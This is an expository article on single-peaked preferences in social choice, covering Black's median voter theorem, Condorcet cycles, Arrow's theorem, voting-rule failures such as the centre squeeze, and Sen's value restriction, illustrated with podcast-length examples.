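# Single-Peaked Preferences: Unimodal Rewards, the Median Voter Theorem and When Choice Becomes Easy

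## Ordered options, peaks and the trouble with unrestricted preferences

Single-peaked preferences apply to options that lie in a line, such as tax rates, bus stops along a road or candidates from left to right. A person with such preferences has one favourite and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea to the study of group decisions in 1948, and it has since become a standard assumption in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. According to Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Black reasoned that people voting on a quantity each have an ideal amount and become less happy as the outcome moves away from it. Most of us would be puzzled by a politician who likes a 20% income tax best, 70% second and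 40% third, because 40% is closer to 20% than 70% is.

Suppose a producer can make podcast episodes of five lengths for two listeners, Ana and Theo. The numbers are how much each listener enjoys an episode of each length, from 0 to 1.

| Minutes | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Theo | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Ana's rewards have a single peak because they climb until 30 minutes and then fall. Theo's climb, drop at 30 and climb again, so they have more than one peak. His preferences are still rational, since he may want something short for the bus and something long for Sunday afternoon.

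The axis is the left-to-right order of the options, and a person's peak is their favourite option. A ranking without ties is single-peaked on an axis if, of any two options on the same side of the peak, the person prefers the one nearer the peak. "Nearer" refers only to the order, not to the number of minutes, so 20 is nearer to 30 than 10 is because it lies between them. Ana's ranking (30, 20, 45, 10, 60) is single-peaked.

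For numerical rewards the corresponding word is unimodal. Ben-Porat, Keinan and Torkan (2026), in *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources*, a study of how a platform can learn what its users like, write the condition as a chain of inequalities. If θ₁, …, θ_K are a user's average rewards along the axis, there must be a position p with

θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θ_p ≥ … ≥ θ_K.

The rewards never fall before the peak and never rise after it. The peak may be at an end of the axis, so a listener who always prefers shorter episodes also has single-peaked preferences. Grofman covers this case in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* by describing a graph whose slope changes sign at most once, from positive to negative.

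### Three tests for a single peak

A valley is an option that a person likes less than some option to its left and some option to its right. Theo has one at 30 minutes, with 20 and 45 both better. Elkind and colleagues prove that, for rankings without ties, each of the following is the same as being single-peaked:

- there is no valley anywhere on the axis;
- there is no valley among three neighbouring options;
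- for every k, the person's k favourite options form an unbroken interval of the axis.

To prove this, suppose a single-peaked ranking has a valley b, with a better option a on its left and a better option c on its right. Then b is not the peak. If the peak lies to the left of b, then b and c are on the same side of it and b is nearer, so the person must prefer b to c, which contradicts the assumption that c is better. If the peak lies to the right of b, the same argument works with a.

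It is enough to check neighbouring options, because any wider valley can be narrowed until it occupies three adjacent places. Theo, for example, has another valley at 45 minutes, since he prefers both 20 and 60, but 30 lies between 20 and 45. If he liked 30 more than 45, it could replace 20 as the outer option, and the valley would span 30, 45 and 60. He likes it less, so 30 is the bottom of a narrower valley formed by 20, 30 and 45, which are neighbours. The same comparison narrows any valley with a gap in it. Checking five options therefore means checking three neighbouring triples instead of all ten triples.

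Ana's top sets are all intervals: {30}, {20, 30}, {20, 30, 45}, {10, 20, 30, 45} and then the full set. Theo's two favourites are 60 and 20, with a hole between them. A hole always means a valley, because the missing option lies between two that the person prefers to it. Conversely, suppose that no top set has a hole, and let b be any option between an option a and the peak. The set of options at least as good as a contains both a and the peak, so it also contains b, and the person prefers b to a, as the original definition requires.

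The economist Kenneth Arrow used the no-valley version in 1951. This version makes it easy to see that single-peaked preferences stay single-peaked when options are removed, because removing options cannot create a valley.

### How many rankings fit

Five options can be ranked without ties in 5! = 120 ways, but only 16 of these rankings are single-peaked on the axis from 10 to 60 minutes. In general, 2^(m−1) of the m! rankings of m options are single-peaked on a fixed axis.

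One can count the single-peaked rankings of m options on a fixed axis from the bottom up. The last-place option must be at one of the two ends of the axis, since anything between them would be a valley. Once it is removed, the next-to-last option must be at one of the two ends of what remains. This gives two choices at each of m − 1 steps, until only the peak is left, so there are 2^(m−1) rankings in total.

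In *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk instead count the rankings by the position of the peak. Once the peak is known, the options on each side of it must be ranked in a fixed order, and only the way the two sequences interleave can vary. For the five episode lengths, one ranking has its peak at 10 minutes, four have it at 20, six at 30, four at 45 and one at 60, which again makes 16. The peak therefore determines the whole ranking only when it is at one end, and it leaves a good deal open when it is in the middle.

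The share of rankings that are single-peaked drops quickly as options are added. With three options, four of the six rankings are single-peaked, and the middle option comes last in the other two. With five options, the share is about 13%. With ten, it is 512 out of 3,628,800, about one in 7,000.

All this assumes that someone has fixed the axis beforehand. Otherwise, the condition rules nothing out for one person, because every ranking is single-peaked for some arrangement of the options, as Conitzer (2007) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*. We can build such an arrangement by placing the favourite first, then going down the ranking and adding each option to the left or right end of the row. Theo ranks the lengths 60, 20, 45, 30, 10. Starting with 60, we add 20 on the right, 45 on the left, 30 on the right and 10 on the left. The row now reads 10,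 45, 60, 20, 30, and Theo's rewards along it are 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5. The valley is gone, but the options are no longer in order of length. Since each option after the favourite can go to either end, Theo's ranking, like any ranking of five options, fits 16 different axes.

Ana and Theo each have 16 axes that suit them, but none in common. Ana ranks 60 last, so 60 must be at one end of any axis that suits her. Theo ranks 60 first, so if it is at one end, his enjoyment must fall all the way to the other. The only axis that allows this is 60, 20, 45, 30, 10, or its mirror image. Along that axis Ana's rewards are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, with a valley at 45, so it doesn't suit her.

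The condition therefore restricts preferences in two situations, when the axis is known in advance and when several people must fit the same one. The list of everyone's preferences is called a profile, and an axis on which everyone in it is single-peaked is a common axis. Ben-Porat and colleagues define the two situations separately. One definition covers tables of rewards whose columns are already in a suitable order, and a weaker one covers tables whose columns could be rearranged to give every user a single peak. In their example, three users' rewards have valleys when the options are ordered from 1 to 5, but none when the order is 1, 2, 5, 4, 3.

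When rankings have no ties, only the two ends of a common axis can come last in anybody's ranking, so if three different options come last, no common axis exists. There may be no common axis even when only two options come last, as Ana and Theo's rankings show, but fast algorithms can determine whether one exists.

### What a single peak leaves open

Suppose a producer knows only that a listener's preferences are single-peaked on length and that the peak is 30 minutes. The five lengths make ten pairs. The listener prefers 30 to each of the other four lengths, which settles four pairs. Single-peakedness settles two more, because the listener must prefer 20 to 10 and 45 to 60. The producer can't tell which length the listener prefers in the remaining four pairs, which each have one length on either side of 30. Conitzer's definition allows for this by saying that if a person with single-peaked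 preferences prefers one option to another, the preferred option is the peak, lies between the peak and the other option, or is on the opposite side of the peak from it.

The rankings 30, 20, 10, 45, 60 and 30, 45, 60, 20, 10 are therefore both single-peaked. The second ranks a 60-minute episode above a 20-minute one, although 20 minutes is much closer to the favourite length, so single-peaked preferences don't always rank the closer option higher.

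"Closer is better" is a stronger assumption, called Euclidean preferences. Every option has a position on a line, every person has an ideal point on it, and each person prefers whichever option is closer to that point. Such preferences are always single-peaked, but many single-peaked rankings do not come from distances. For example, no ideal length produces the ranking of the listener whose favourite is 30 minutes and who prefers 60 to 20. An ideal length closer to 60 than to 20 has to be above 40 minutes, and the listener would then prefer 45 to 30.

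The number of possible rankings also shows the gap between distance-based and single-peaked preferences. As the ideal point moves along the ruler, the ranking changes only when the point passes the midpoint between two options. Five options form ten pairs, so there are at most ten midpoints and 11 distance-based rankings, compared with 16 single-peaked ones. With ten options, the maximum is 46, compared with 512. Elkind and colleagues derive the same maximum, m(m−1)/2 + 1 for m options, for any group whose members rank options by distance on a shared line.

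Two other properties often slip in when people draw a single-peaked curve. One is symmetry, which means that options equally far from the peak on its two sides are equally good. Ana's rewards one step to either side of the peak are 0.6 and 0.5, so by steps they are not symmetric. (By minutes the question does not arise, as no two of the other four lengths are equally far from 30.)

The other is concavity. Rewards are concave if equal steps in one direction bring gains that never grow, or losses that never shrink. Ana's reward falls by 0.4 from 30 to 45 minutes but by only 0.3 over the next 15, so her rewards are not concave. Bell-shaped curves aren't concave either, because they flatten out in the tails. Concavity also requires numerical rewards and measured distances. A single-peaked ranking requires neither, which is a large part of its appeal when the only data are ballots.

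### Ties, flat stretches and the upside-down case

The rankings so far have had no ties, but numerical rewards often do. Elkind and colleagues distinguish three versions of single-peaked preferences that differ in which ties they allow. Black required a unique peak and strict decline on each side, but allowed a tie between two options on opposite sides. "Single-plateaued" preferences allow ties only among the best options, which must be neighbours. The widest version allows any ties that can be broken to give a single-peaked ranking. The chain of inequalities from Ben-Porat and colleagues amounts to this widest version, since it uses ≤ and ≥ throughout. Where several options tie for best, they pick one arbitrarily and call it the peak.

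| Rewards for 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 minutes | Black's version | Single-plateaued | Unimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | no | no | yes |

The choice is more than bookkeeping, because some guarantees about majority voting hold under Black's version and fail under the widest one.

Checking every three neighbouring options for a middle one worse than both others can also miss a valley when neighbours tie. With rewards of 0.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, this test finds nothing because the two lengths with a reward of 0.5 tie. Yet 30 minutes is worse than both 20 and 60, so there is a valley with a flat floor. When there are ties, one can instead look for valleys of any width, or check that the options at least as good as any given one form an interval.

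Turning a single-peaked ranking upside down gives a single-dipped one, which some authors call single-caved. The person has one worst option, and options get better in both directions away from it, so the favourite is always at one end of the axis. The usual example is the site of a polluting factory, which residents want as far from home as possible. Two rankings on any axis, the axis read forwards and the axis read backwards, are both single-peaked and single-dipped. Theo's rewards, which rise, fall and rise again, are neither.

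### Why a group would want a restriction

A valley causes no difficulty when Theo listens alone, since Theo can pick the hour-long episode. The trouble starts when several people must settle on one option, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose Iris, Jon and Kim listen together and must agree on 10, 30 or 60 minutes.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 10 | 30 | 60 |
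| Jon | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Kim | 60 | 10 | 30 |

They vote on the lengths two at a time. Between 10 and 30, Iris and Kim prefer 10, so 10 wins by two votes to one. Between 30 and 60, Iris and Jon prefer 30, so 30 wins by two to one. Between 10 and 60, Jon and Kim prefer 60, so 60 wins by two to one, even though 10 beat 30 and 30 beat 60.

The majority relation, which is the result of comparing every pair by majority vote, is thus a cycle in which 10 beats 30, 30 beats 60 and 60 beats 10. No length is a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other one in a pairwise vote. Whichever length the three choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative. The cycle comes from combining their votes, since each person's own ranking is consistent.

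If the group decides by knockout, the order of the votes determines the result, so whoever sets the order can get any of the three lengths. If the group votes on 10 against 30 first and then on the winner against 60, it ends up with 60. If it starts with 30 against 60, it ends up with 10, and if it starts with 60 against 10, it ends up with 30.

Iris and Jon are both single-peaked on length, but Kim has a valley at 30. Reordering the lengths would not make all three people single-peaked, because whichever length is in the middle comes last for somebody. If they had all been single-peaked on the same ordering, the cycle could not have arisen. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that suggest cycles are rare in real elections, but a voting rule still has to produce a result when one occurs.

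The problem is not limited to majority voting. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two options, no procedure can turn every possible profile into a group ranking, with ties allowed, while meeting three modest conditions. The group ranking must follow any strict preference that everyone shares, its comparison of two options must depend only on people's preferences between those two, and there must be no one person whose strict preferences it always follows. Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions and fails only because it can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking.

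That theorem depends heavily on the requirement that a procedure handle every possible profile. With three people, three options and ties allowed, there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles, according to the entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Arrow imposed the requirement because one may have to choose a procedure before knowing anything about people's tastes. But when the options lie on a line, one often knows something about those tastes in advance.

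Iris, Jon and Kim could have 6³ = 216 preference profiles without ties. In 64 of them, all three people are single-peaked on length. In 168, they are all single-peaked on some common axis, whether length or another. In the remaining 48, each option comes last for exactly one person, and only 12 of those 48 produce a cycle. A common axis is therefore enough to prevent a cycle in this small group, but it isn't necessary, since 36 profiles without one also avoid cycles.

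## The median voter theorem of Black and Arrow, 1948 to 1951

If three people have single-peaked preferences over three options on a common axis, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the same is true for any number of people and options, and showed how to find the winner without holding every pairwise vote.

Black studied mathematics and physics at Glasgow before switching to economics. Ronald Coase, an economist and close friend, recalls in Black and Newing's *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1998) that Black found his subject in a lecture on politics. Vlek's lecture slides on the 1948 article, *Duncan Black* (2009), describe a committee whose members can each rank the motions and vote according to their rankings. The committee puts every motion against every other and adopts the Condorcet winner, the motion that beats all the others, if there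 is one. There can't be two, since each would have to beat the other.

In Vlek's reading, Black mainly wanted a quick way to find the winner and was not arguing for one voting rule over another. A committee that compares every pair of ten motions must vote 45 times. If its members' preferences are single-peaked on a common axis, they need only name their favourites.

### The middle voter's favourite beats every rival

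If an odd number of voters are ordered by the position of their peaks, with ties in any order, the one in the middle is the median voter. Black's theorem is that the median voter's peak is the Condorcet winner.

Suppose five listeners have their peaks at 10, 20, 20, 45 and 60 minutes. The median peak is 20. Against 10, it gets the votes of the four listeners whose peaks are at 20 or above. Against 30, 45 or 60, it gets the votes of the three listeners whose peaks are at 10, 20 and 20.

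The general proof works the same way. Let there be n = 2k + 1 voters, so voter k + 1 is the median. Let c be that voter's peak and a be any other option.

- If a is to the left of c, consider the median voter and the k voters to the right. Their peaks are at c or further right, so each of them passes c before reaching a. All of them therefore prefer c to a.
- If a is to the right of c, the median voter and the k voters to the left prefer c to a for the same reason.

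In both cases c gets at least k + 1 of the 2k + 1 votes, which is a majority.

The proof never compares two options on opposite sides of somebody's peak. Single-peakedness does not determine those comparisons, and the winner is the same however people make them. The winner also does not depend on how far out the outer peaks are, which is also why the median is strategyproof. If the listener who likes 60 minutes best changed to 45, 20 would still win, although the average of the peaks would fall from 31 minutes to 28. The winner does not have to be in the middle of the axis. If three of the five listeners liked 10 minutes best, 10 would win.

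The proof does require that voters strictly prefer the nearer of two options on the same side of the peak. Black's version of the condition includes this, but the unimodal version allows flat stretches, and the theorem can then fail. Suppose five listeners have these rewards:

| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listeners, each | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One listener | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
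| Two listeners, each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Every row is unimodal, and the median voter's peak is 30. But the last two listeners don't care whether they get 10 or 30. If they abstain from that vote, 10 beats 30 by two votes to one. 30 beats 60 by three to two, and 60 beats 10 by three to two, so the votes form a cycle.

### The majority's own ranking

When preferences are single-peaked on a common axis, rankings have no ties and the number of voters is odd, the majority relation is transitive, which means that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. The group therefore has a full ranking from best to worst, as well as a winner.

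Elkind and colleagues give a short proof that the majority relation is transitive. Every pair has a winner, so if the relation were not transitive, some three options would form a cycle. One of them, m, lies between the other two on the axis. Let x be the option that beats m, and let y be the remaining option, which must beat x to complete the cycle. A majority prefers x to m, and a majority prefers y to x. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that person ranks y above x and x above m. This person therefore ranks m below an option on each side of it, which is a valley. Nobody in the group has a valley, so there can be no cycle.

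The majority's ranking is also single-peaked on the same axis, and its top option is c, the median voter's peak. The median voter and everyone to the left have their peaks at c or further left, so for any two options to the right of c, they all prefer the one nearer to c. They are a majority, so that option wins. The same argument works on the left of c.

We can find the whole ranking by applying the theorem repeatedly. The median voter's peak ranks first. We then delete it and find the median of everyone's favourites among the remaining options, which ranks second, and so on. Deleting an option cannot create a valley, so the theorem still applies.

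Calver, Pallan and colleagues (2026), in *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences*, do this for 211 voters and four candidates. From left to right, candidates A, B, C and D have 50, 51, 90 and 20 first places. The median voter, the 106th, supports C, so C is the Condorcet winner. With C removed, the median voter's favourite is B, and with B also removed it is A, so the majority's ranking is C, B, A, D. First places alone determine only the winner, and B comes second only if at least five of C's 90 supporters prefer B to D.

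The person in the middle can change from step to step, so the majority's ranking may not match any one person's. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters and four options, which are rewritten here as episode lengths.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Omar | 20 | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Priya | 30 | 20 | 10 | 45 |

Omar is the median voter, so his favourite, 20, comes first. Without 20, the three favourites are 10, 30 and 30, which puts 30 second. With 30 also removed, the favourites are 10, 45 and 10, which puts 10 third. The majority's ranking is therefore 20, 30, 10, 45, which none of the three people holds. Omar's favourite wins, but he prefers 45 to 10 and the majority prefers 10 to 45. In single-crossing profiles with an odd number of voters, by contrast, one voter's ranking always matches the majority's.

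### Even numbers of voters

An even number of voters has two middle peaks. Suppose six listeners have their peaks at 10, 10, 20, 45, 45 and 60 minutes. The middle peaks are 20 and 45, and no majority prefers anything to 20, 30 or 45. Although 30 is nobody's favourite, the three listeners with the highest peaks prefer it to anything shorter, and the three with the lowest peaks prefer it to anything longer. It therefore gets at least half the votes against any other length and cannot lose, though it may tie.

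In general, the unbeaten options are the two middle peaks and everything between them. Any option outside this range loses to the middle peak nearer to it. If the two middle voters have the same peak, there is again a single winner. Black gave the chair a casting vote to settle a tie between the middle peaks.

Ties also weaken the result about rankings. Suppose two listeners rank three lengths 20, 10, 30 and two others rank them 30, 20, 10. Then 10 ties with 30, and 30 ties with 20, but all four people prefer 20 to 10, so "at least as good as" is not transitive for this group. "Beats" is still transitive, because the earlier proof requires only that a majority and a half of the same group share a member, and they always do.

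### What Arrow added, and the dispute over priority

Kenneth Arrow arrived at Black's result independently. According to a talk abstract from the University of Lausanne, he worked it out at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago, and found about a month later that Black had already published it. Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, where researchers were using game theory to study military conflict. The philosopher Olaf Helmer wondered how countries could have utility functions, as the players in those games did. Trying to answer him led Arrow to the impossibility theorem, which he wrote up in a RAND report that September and published in his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

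The impossibility theorem made Black's result more important. Pairwise majority voting fails Arrow's conditions only because it can produce cycles, and it produces none when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on a common axis. Black had also noticed that the majority relation is transitive in this case, but for a committee this mainly meant fewer votes. Transitivity was essential to Arrow because he was looking for a group ranking.

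*Duncan Black and group decision-making* (Igersheim, 2025) uses the papers of Black, Coase and the economist Gordon Tullock to reconstruct the dispute over who deserved the credit. In November 1949 Black and his co-author R. A. Newing submitted a second paper to the journal *Econometrica*. According to the University of Lausanne abstract, the managing editor took a year and a half to accept it, on condition that they revise it to take account of Arrow's work. Black was furious to learn that the editor also worked at the Cowles Commission, Arrow's institution. Arrow's book overshadowed Black's work for years before Black gained recognition, with help from Coase, Tullock and the political scientist William Riker.

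### Other voting rules can miss the median

Black's committee compares motions two at a time, but most elections don't compare candidates this way, so the median voter's favourite can lose. Suppose 101 voters rank three candidates, who are placed along the axis in the order L, C, R.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | C | R |
| 10 | C | L | R |
| 15 | C | R | L |
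| 36 | R | C | L |

Everyone is single-peaked, and the 51st voter from the left supports C. In pairwise votes C beats L by 61 to 40 and R by 65 to 36. Two common voting rules nevertheless give other results:

- Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins. L has 40, R has 36 and C has 25, so L wins.
- Under instant runoff, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each of their ballots passes to the next choice on it. C drops out, ten ballots go to L and 15 go to R, and R wins by 51 to 50.

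Plurality does especially badly here because it elects L, who loses to both of the others in pairwise votes. The majority's ranking is C, R, L. Instant runoff can't elect a candidate who loses every pairwise vote, because such a candidate would lose the final round.

C loses first places to neighbours on both sides. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) call this a centre squeeze. They point out that, with three candidates, instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first places, because a Condorcet winner who survives the first round always wins the second.

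They also prove that if voters are single-peaked and rank all three candidates, the instant-runoff winner never has the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so only the two outer candidates receive last places. If more than half the voters rank one of them last, a majority prefers each of the other two candidates to that one, and instant runoff cannot elect a candidate who loses both head-to-head contests. In the example, 51 voters rank L last and 50 rank R last.

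McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 elections for each of several arrangements of voters and candidates to see how often instant runoff chooses badly. In the one-dimensional simulations, 4,001 voters ranked three candidates by distance along a line. The worst candidate, meaning the one with the greatest total distance from the voters, won 0.19% of elections when the voters formed one central cluster, 0.69% when they formed two equal, fairly separate clusters, and 3.68% when one of the two clusters held 60% of the voters. With two equal clusters and about 35% of voters naming only one candidate, the figure rose to 9.8%. These figures count only wins by the worst candidate, and instant runoff can miss the Condorcet winner without electing the worst candidate.

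Instant runoff can also give people a reason to stay at home. In the example, R wins, although L's 40 supporters prefer C to R. If 16 of them don't vote, L has 24 first places and drops out instead of C. L's remaining ballots go to C, who beats R 49 to 36.

Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, looked for such groups in simulated profiles. With nine options, up to about 95% of profiles had at least one group that could gain by abstaining. That figure comes from profile-generating methods that give every option an equal chance of being a voter's peak, which puts many voters at the ends of the axis. Members of such a group also might not know to stay at home. In most simulated elections with five options, abstention by one, two or three voters with the same ranking changed nothing.

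When voters have single-peaked preferences and the rule always elects the Condorcet winner, no group can gain by leaving the electorate. If a wins and some voters who prefer b to a leave, a's lead over b grows. The remaining voters still have single-peaked preferences, so some option is still unbeaten, and it cannot be b because a beats b.

A similar squeeze can happen when a group elects several people at once. Under bloc voting, each person votes for as many candidates as there are seats, and the candidates with the most votes win. Calver and colleagues give an example with 61 voters, two seats and five candidates, labelled A to E from left to right.

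| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | B, A, C, D, E |
| 10 | C, B, A, D, E |
| 11 | C, D, E, B, A |
| 20 | D, E, C, B, A |

D gets 31 votes, B gets 30 and C gets 21, so B and D take the seats. But C beats each of them by 41 to 20 in pairwise votes.

This cannot happen when the number of seats, k, is at least half the number of candidates. Calver and colleagues prove that the winners are then next to each other on the axis and that each of them beats every loser in a pairwise vote. The winners are adjacent because each voter's k favourites form an unbroken interval. For example, if k is at least three, any interval of k candidates that includes the second from the left also includes the third, so the third gets at least as many votes as the second. Applying the same reasoning from both ends rules out a gap between winners when k is at least half the number of candidates.

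With fewer seats, the risk depends on where the voters are. In simulations with five candidates and two seats, B and D won together in 20% of elections when voters formed one central cluster, and in 42% when they formed two clusters. When Calver and colleagues drew profiles at random from all single-peaked profiles, B and D won together in fewer than 1% of elections.

### The median and total reward

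The median is the best choice for the group in one sense, because it minimises the total distance to everyone's peak. Moving one minute to the right of the median peak takes the median voter and everyone to the left one minute further from their peaks. The remaining voters, who are a minority, each get at most one minute closer, so the total rises. The same is true of a move to the left.

For the five listeners with peaks at 10, 20, 20, 45 and 60 minutes, the total distance from their peaks is 75 minutes if the episode lasts 20 minutes and 85 if it lasts 30. But if each listener's loss grew with the square of the distance, rather than the distance itself, the best of the five lengths would be 30, which is closest to the average peak.

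The median can do much worse when some people care more than others. Suppose three listeners have these rewards:

| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listeners, each | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One listener | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The median voter's favourite length is 10, which has the lowest total reward. The majority ranks the lengths 10, 30, 60, the reverse of their order by total reward. A pairwise vote counts only how many people prefer an option, so two listeners with a slight preference outvote one with a strong preference.

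McCune and Wilson note that a Condorcet winner can have the lowest total utility even when utility depends only on each voter's distance from the candidate. Suppose 51 voters stand at position 0 on a line and 50 stand at position 100, with one candidate at −10 and another at 11. The first candidate is closer to the 51 voters and wins, but the voters' distances from that candidate add up to 6,010, compared with 5,011 for the second. The median position, 0, minimises total distance, but neither candidate stands there.

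Adding up rewards can also destroy the single peak. Suppose one person's rewards for three evenly spaced options are (1, 0.2, 0) and another's are (0, 0.2, 1). Both are unimodal, but their sum is (1, 0.4, 1), which has a valley in the middle. A majority ranking, by contrast, keeps the single peak when voters have single-peaked preferences and their number is odd. The sum would also keep it if everyone's rewards were concave, because a sum of concave rewards is concave. Neither person's rewards are concave here, since they fall by 0.8 on the first step away from the favourite and by only 0.2 on the next.

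This matters when searching for the option with the highest total. If a third person has the same rewards as the second, the totals become (1, 0.6, 2). Someone who starts at the left and moves right only while the total rises will stay at the first option, whose total is half that of the right-hand option.

### Do parties move to the centre?

"Median voter theorem" is also the name of a claim about political parties. Harold Hotelling argued in 1929 that competing businesses tend to become alike, and Anthony Downs applied the idea to elections in 1957. Suppose two parties care only about winning and can adopt any policy, and everyone votes for the party whose policy they prefer. If one party is away from the median, the other can win by moving there, so both parties end up at the median.

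Black's theorem concerns votes between options in a fixed set. It does not involve parties, so it does not include the claim that parties converge. Convergence also depends on what parties want, how freely they can move and who turns out to vote.

*Single-Peakedness Does Not Prevent Leapfrogging under Abstention* (Ray and Pai, 2026) shows how far from the centre parties can end up when turnout depends on their policies. In the model, each party has an ideal policy but prefers winning to a tie and a tie to losing, whatever the policy. If two policies would bring the same result, it chooses the one it likes better. The parties leapfrog if each adopts a policy beyond the other's ideal, so that the left-wing party stands to the right of the right-wing one.

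If the same people always vote, leapfrogging can't last. Suppose the left-wing party has moved to the far right and its opponent to the far left. The left-wing party can return to its ideal policy, which lies between the two. Because voters' preferences are single-peaked, anyone who preferred the party's far-right policy to the opponent's policy also prefers the party's ideal to the opponent's policy. The party loses no votes and gets a policy it likes better, so it will move.

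Ray and Pai then let voters abstain if neither party offers them an acceptable policy. Their example has seven policies, numbered from left to right, and four voters with peaks at 1, 2, 6 and 7. The left-wing party's ideal is 3 and the right-wing party's is 5, but the left-wing party offers 6 and the right-wing party offers 2. All four voters vote, and the election is a tie.

If the left-wing party returns to 3, the two voters on the right find both parties unacceptable and stay at home. The two on the left still vote for policy 2, so the left-wing party loses. The same happens at 4. At 5 it keeps one of the right-hand voters but loses two to one. It can avoid defeat only at 1, 2, 6 or 7, and of these it likes 6 best. The right-wing party is in the mirror-image position, so neither has a reason to move. If everyone had to vote, policy 3 would tie with policy 2, and the left-wing party would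 go back to its ideal.

The example also depends on how each party compares policies on opposite sides of its peak, which single-peakedness does not determine. The left-wing party prefers a policy three steps to the right of its ideal to one that is one step to the left, while the right-wing party has the opposite bias. Ray and Pai prove that leapfrogging is impossible if both parties make such comparisons in the same way, for instance if each always prefers the policy fewer steps from its ideal.

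## How far the condition can be relaxed, and where it fails, from the 1960s

A common axis is enough to prevent cycles, but some profiles without one have no cycles either. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a weaker condition, now known as value restriction, that also rules out cycles.

A profile is value-restricted if every set of three options contains one that nobody ranks first among the three, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Different triples may meet the condition in different ways. Single-peaked profiles meet it with "never last", because anyone who ranked the middle one of three options last would have a valley in their preferences. Single-dipped profiles meet it with "never first". The "never second" case arises when people treat some options as a block. For example, if a producer offers two interviews and a quiz, and each listener prefers either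 both interviews to the quiz or the quiz to both interviews, nobody ranks the quiz second.

Elkind and colleagues give a short proof that an odd number of voters with a value-restricted profile cannot produce a cycle. Suppose a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Any two majorities share a voter, so at least one voter must rank the options a > b > c, another b > c > a, and a third c > a > b. Each option then comes first in one of these rankings, second in another and last in the third, which violates value restriction.

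Conversely, any profile that violates value restriction contains three such rankings. The six rankings of three options form two cycles, (abc, bca, cab) and (acb, cba, bac). A profile that contains neither full cycle must omit at least one ranking from each, and there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to choose that pair. Barring one option from one place also removes one ranking from each cycle. For example, if b never comes last, cab and acb are excluded. The nine combinations of an option and a place match the nine pairs exactly.

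Suppose every voter may choose any ranking from a permitted list. Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that value restriction is the weakest condition on the list that guarantees a transitive majority relation for every odd number of voters. For example, a list containing abc, bca and cab violates value restriction, and 101 voters produce a cycle if 50 choose the first ranking, 50 the second and one the third.

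A particular profile can still violate the condition and have no cycle. If three listeners share Kim's ranking of 60, 10, 30 while Iris and Jon keep theirs, the profile contains Condorcet's three rankings, but Kim's group is a majority, so its ranking wins.

### What single-peakedness adds to "never last"

Even if every triple has an option that nobody puts last, there may be no common axis. Any two people satisfy this "never last" condition, since they can put at most two of any three options last, but Ana and Theo have no common axis. Each triple has an order that works for both of them, but no single order of all the options works for every triple.

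Ballester and Haeringer (2010), in *A characterization of the single-peaked domain*, trace the observation to the economist Ken-ichi Inada, who gave an example in 1964 with four people and four options. They found that two people are enough for such an example, and that adding one requirement guarantees single-peaked preferences. The requirement is that no two people rank three options in opposite orders while both preferring some fourth option to the middle one. Ana and Theo violate it because Ana ranks 30, 45, 60 and Theo ranks 60, 45, 30, but both prefer 20 to 45.

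This rules out a common axis. Suppose the first person ranks three options a, b, c from best to worst, the second ranks them c, b, a, and both prefer d to b. Among the four options, the first person puts c last and the second puts a last, so a and c must be at the ends of any common axis. The first person's two favourites are a and d, and the second's are c and d, so d must be next to both a and c. That is impossible because b must also lie between a and c.

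A profile has a common axis exactly when it satisfies both requirements. Apart from changes of name, there are five ways to violate them:

| Pattern | One person | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c | b c a | c a b |
| 2 | a b c | c b a | a c b |
| 3 | d a b c | d c b a | |
| 4 | d a b c | c d b a | |
| 5 | a d b c | c d b a | |

Any profile without a common axis, however large, contains at least one of these patterns among some of its people and options. Ana and Theo's rankings contain the fifth pattern, with 30 as a, 45 as b, 60 as c and 20 as d.

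Only the first pattern can produce a cycle. Excluding the other four as well guarantees an axis, which is needed to find the winner by taking the median of the favourites.

### Lining up the voters instead of the options

Economists studying income tax in the 1970s found a different condition, which orders the voters. A profile is single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line so that, for each pair of options, everyone who prefers one is on the same side of everyone who prefers the other. With income tax, the line runs from rich to poor.

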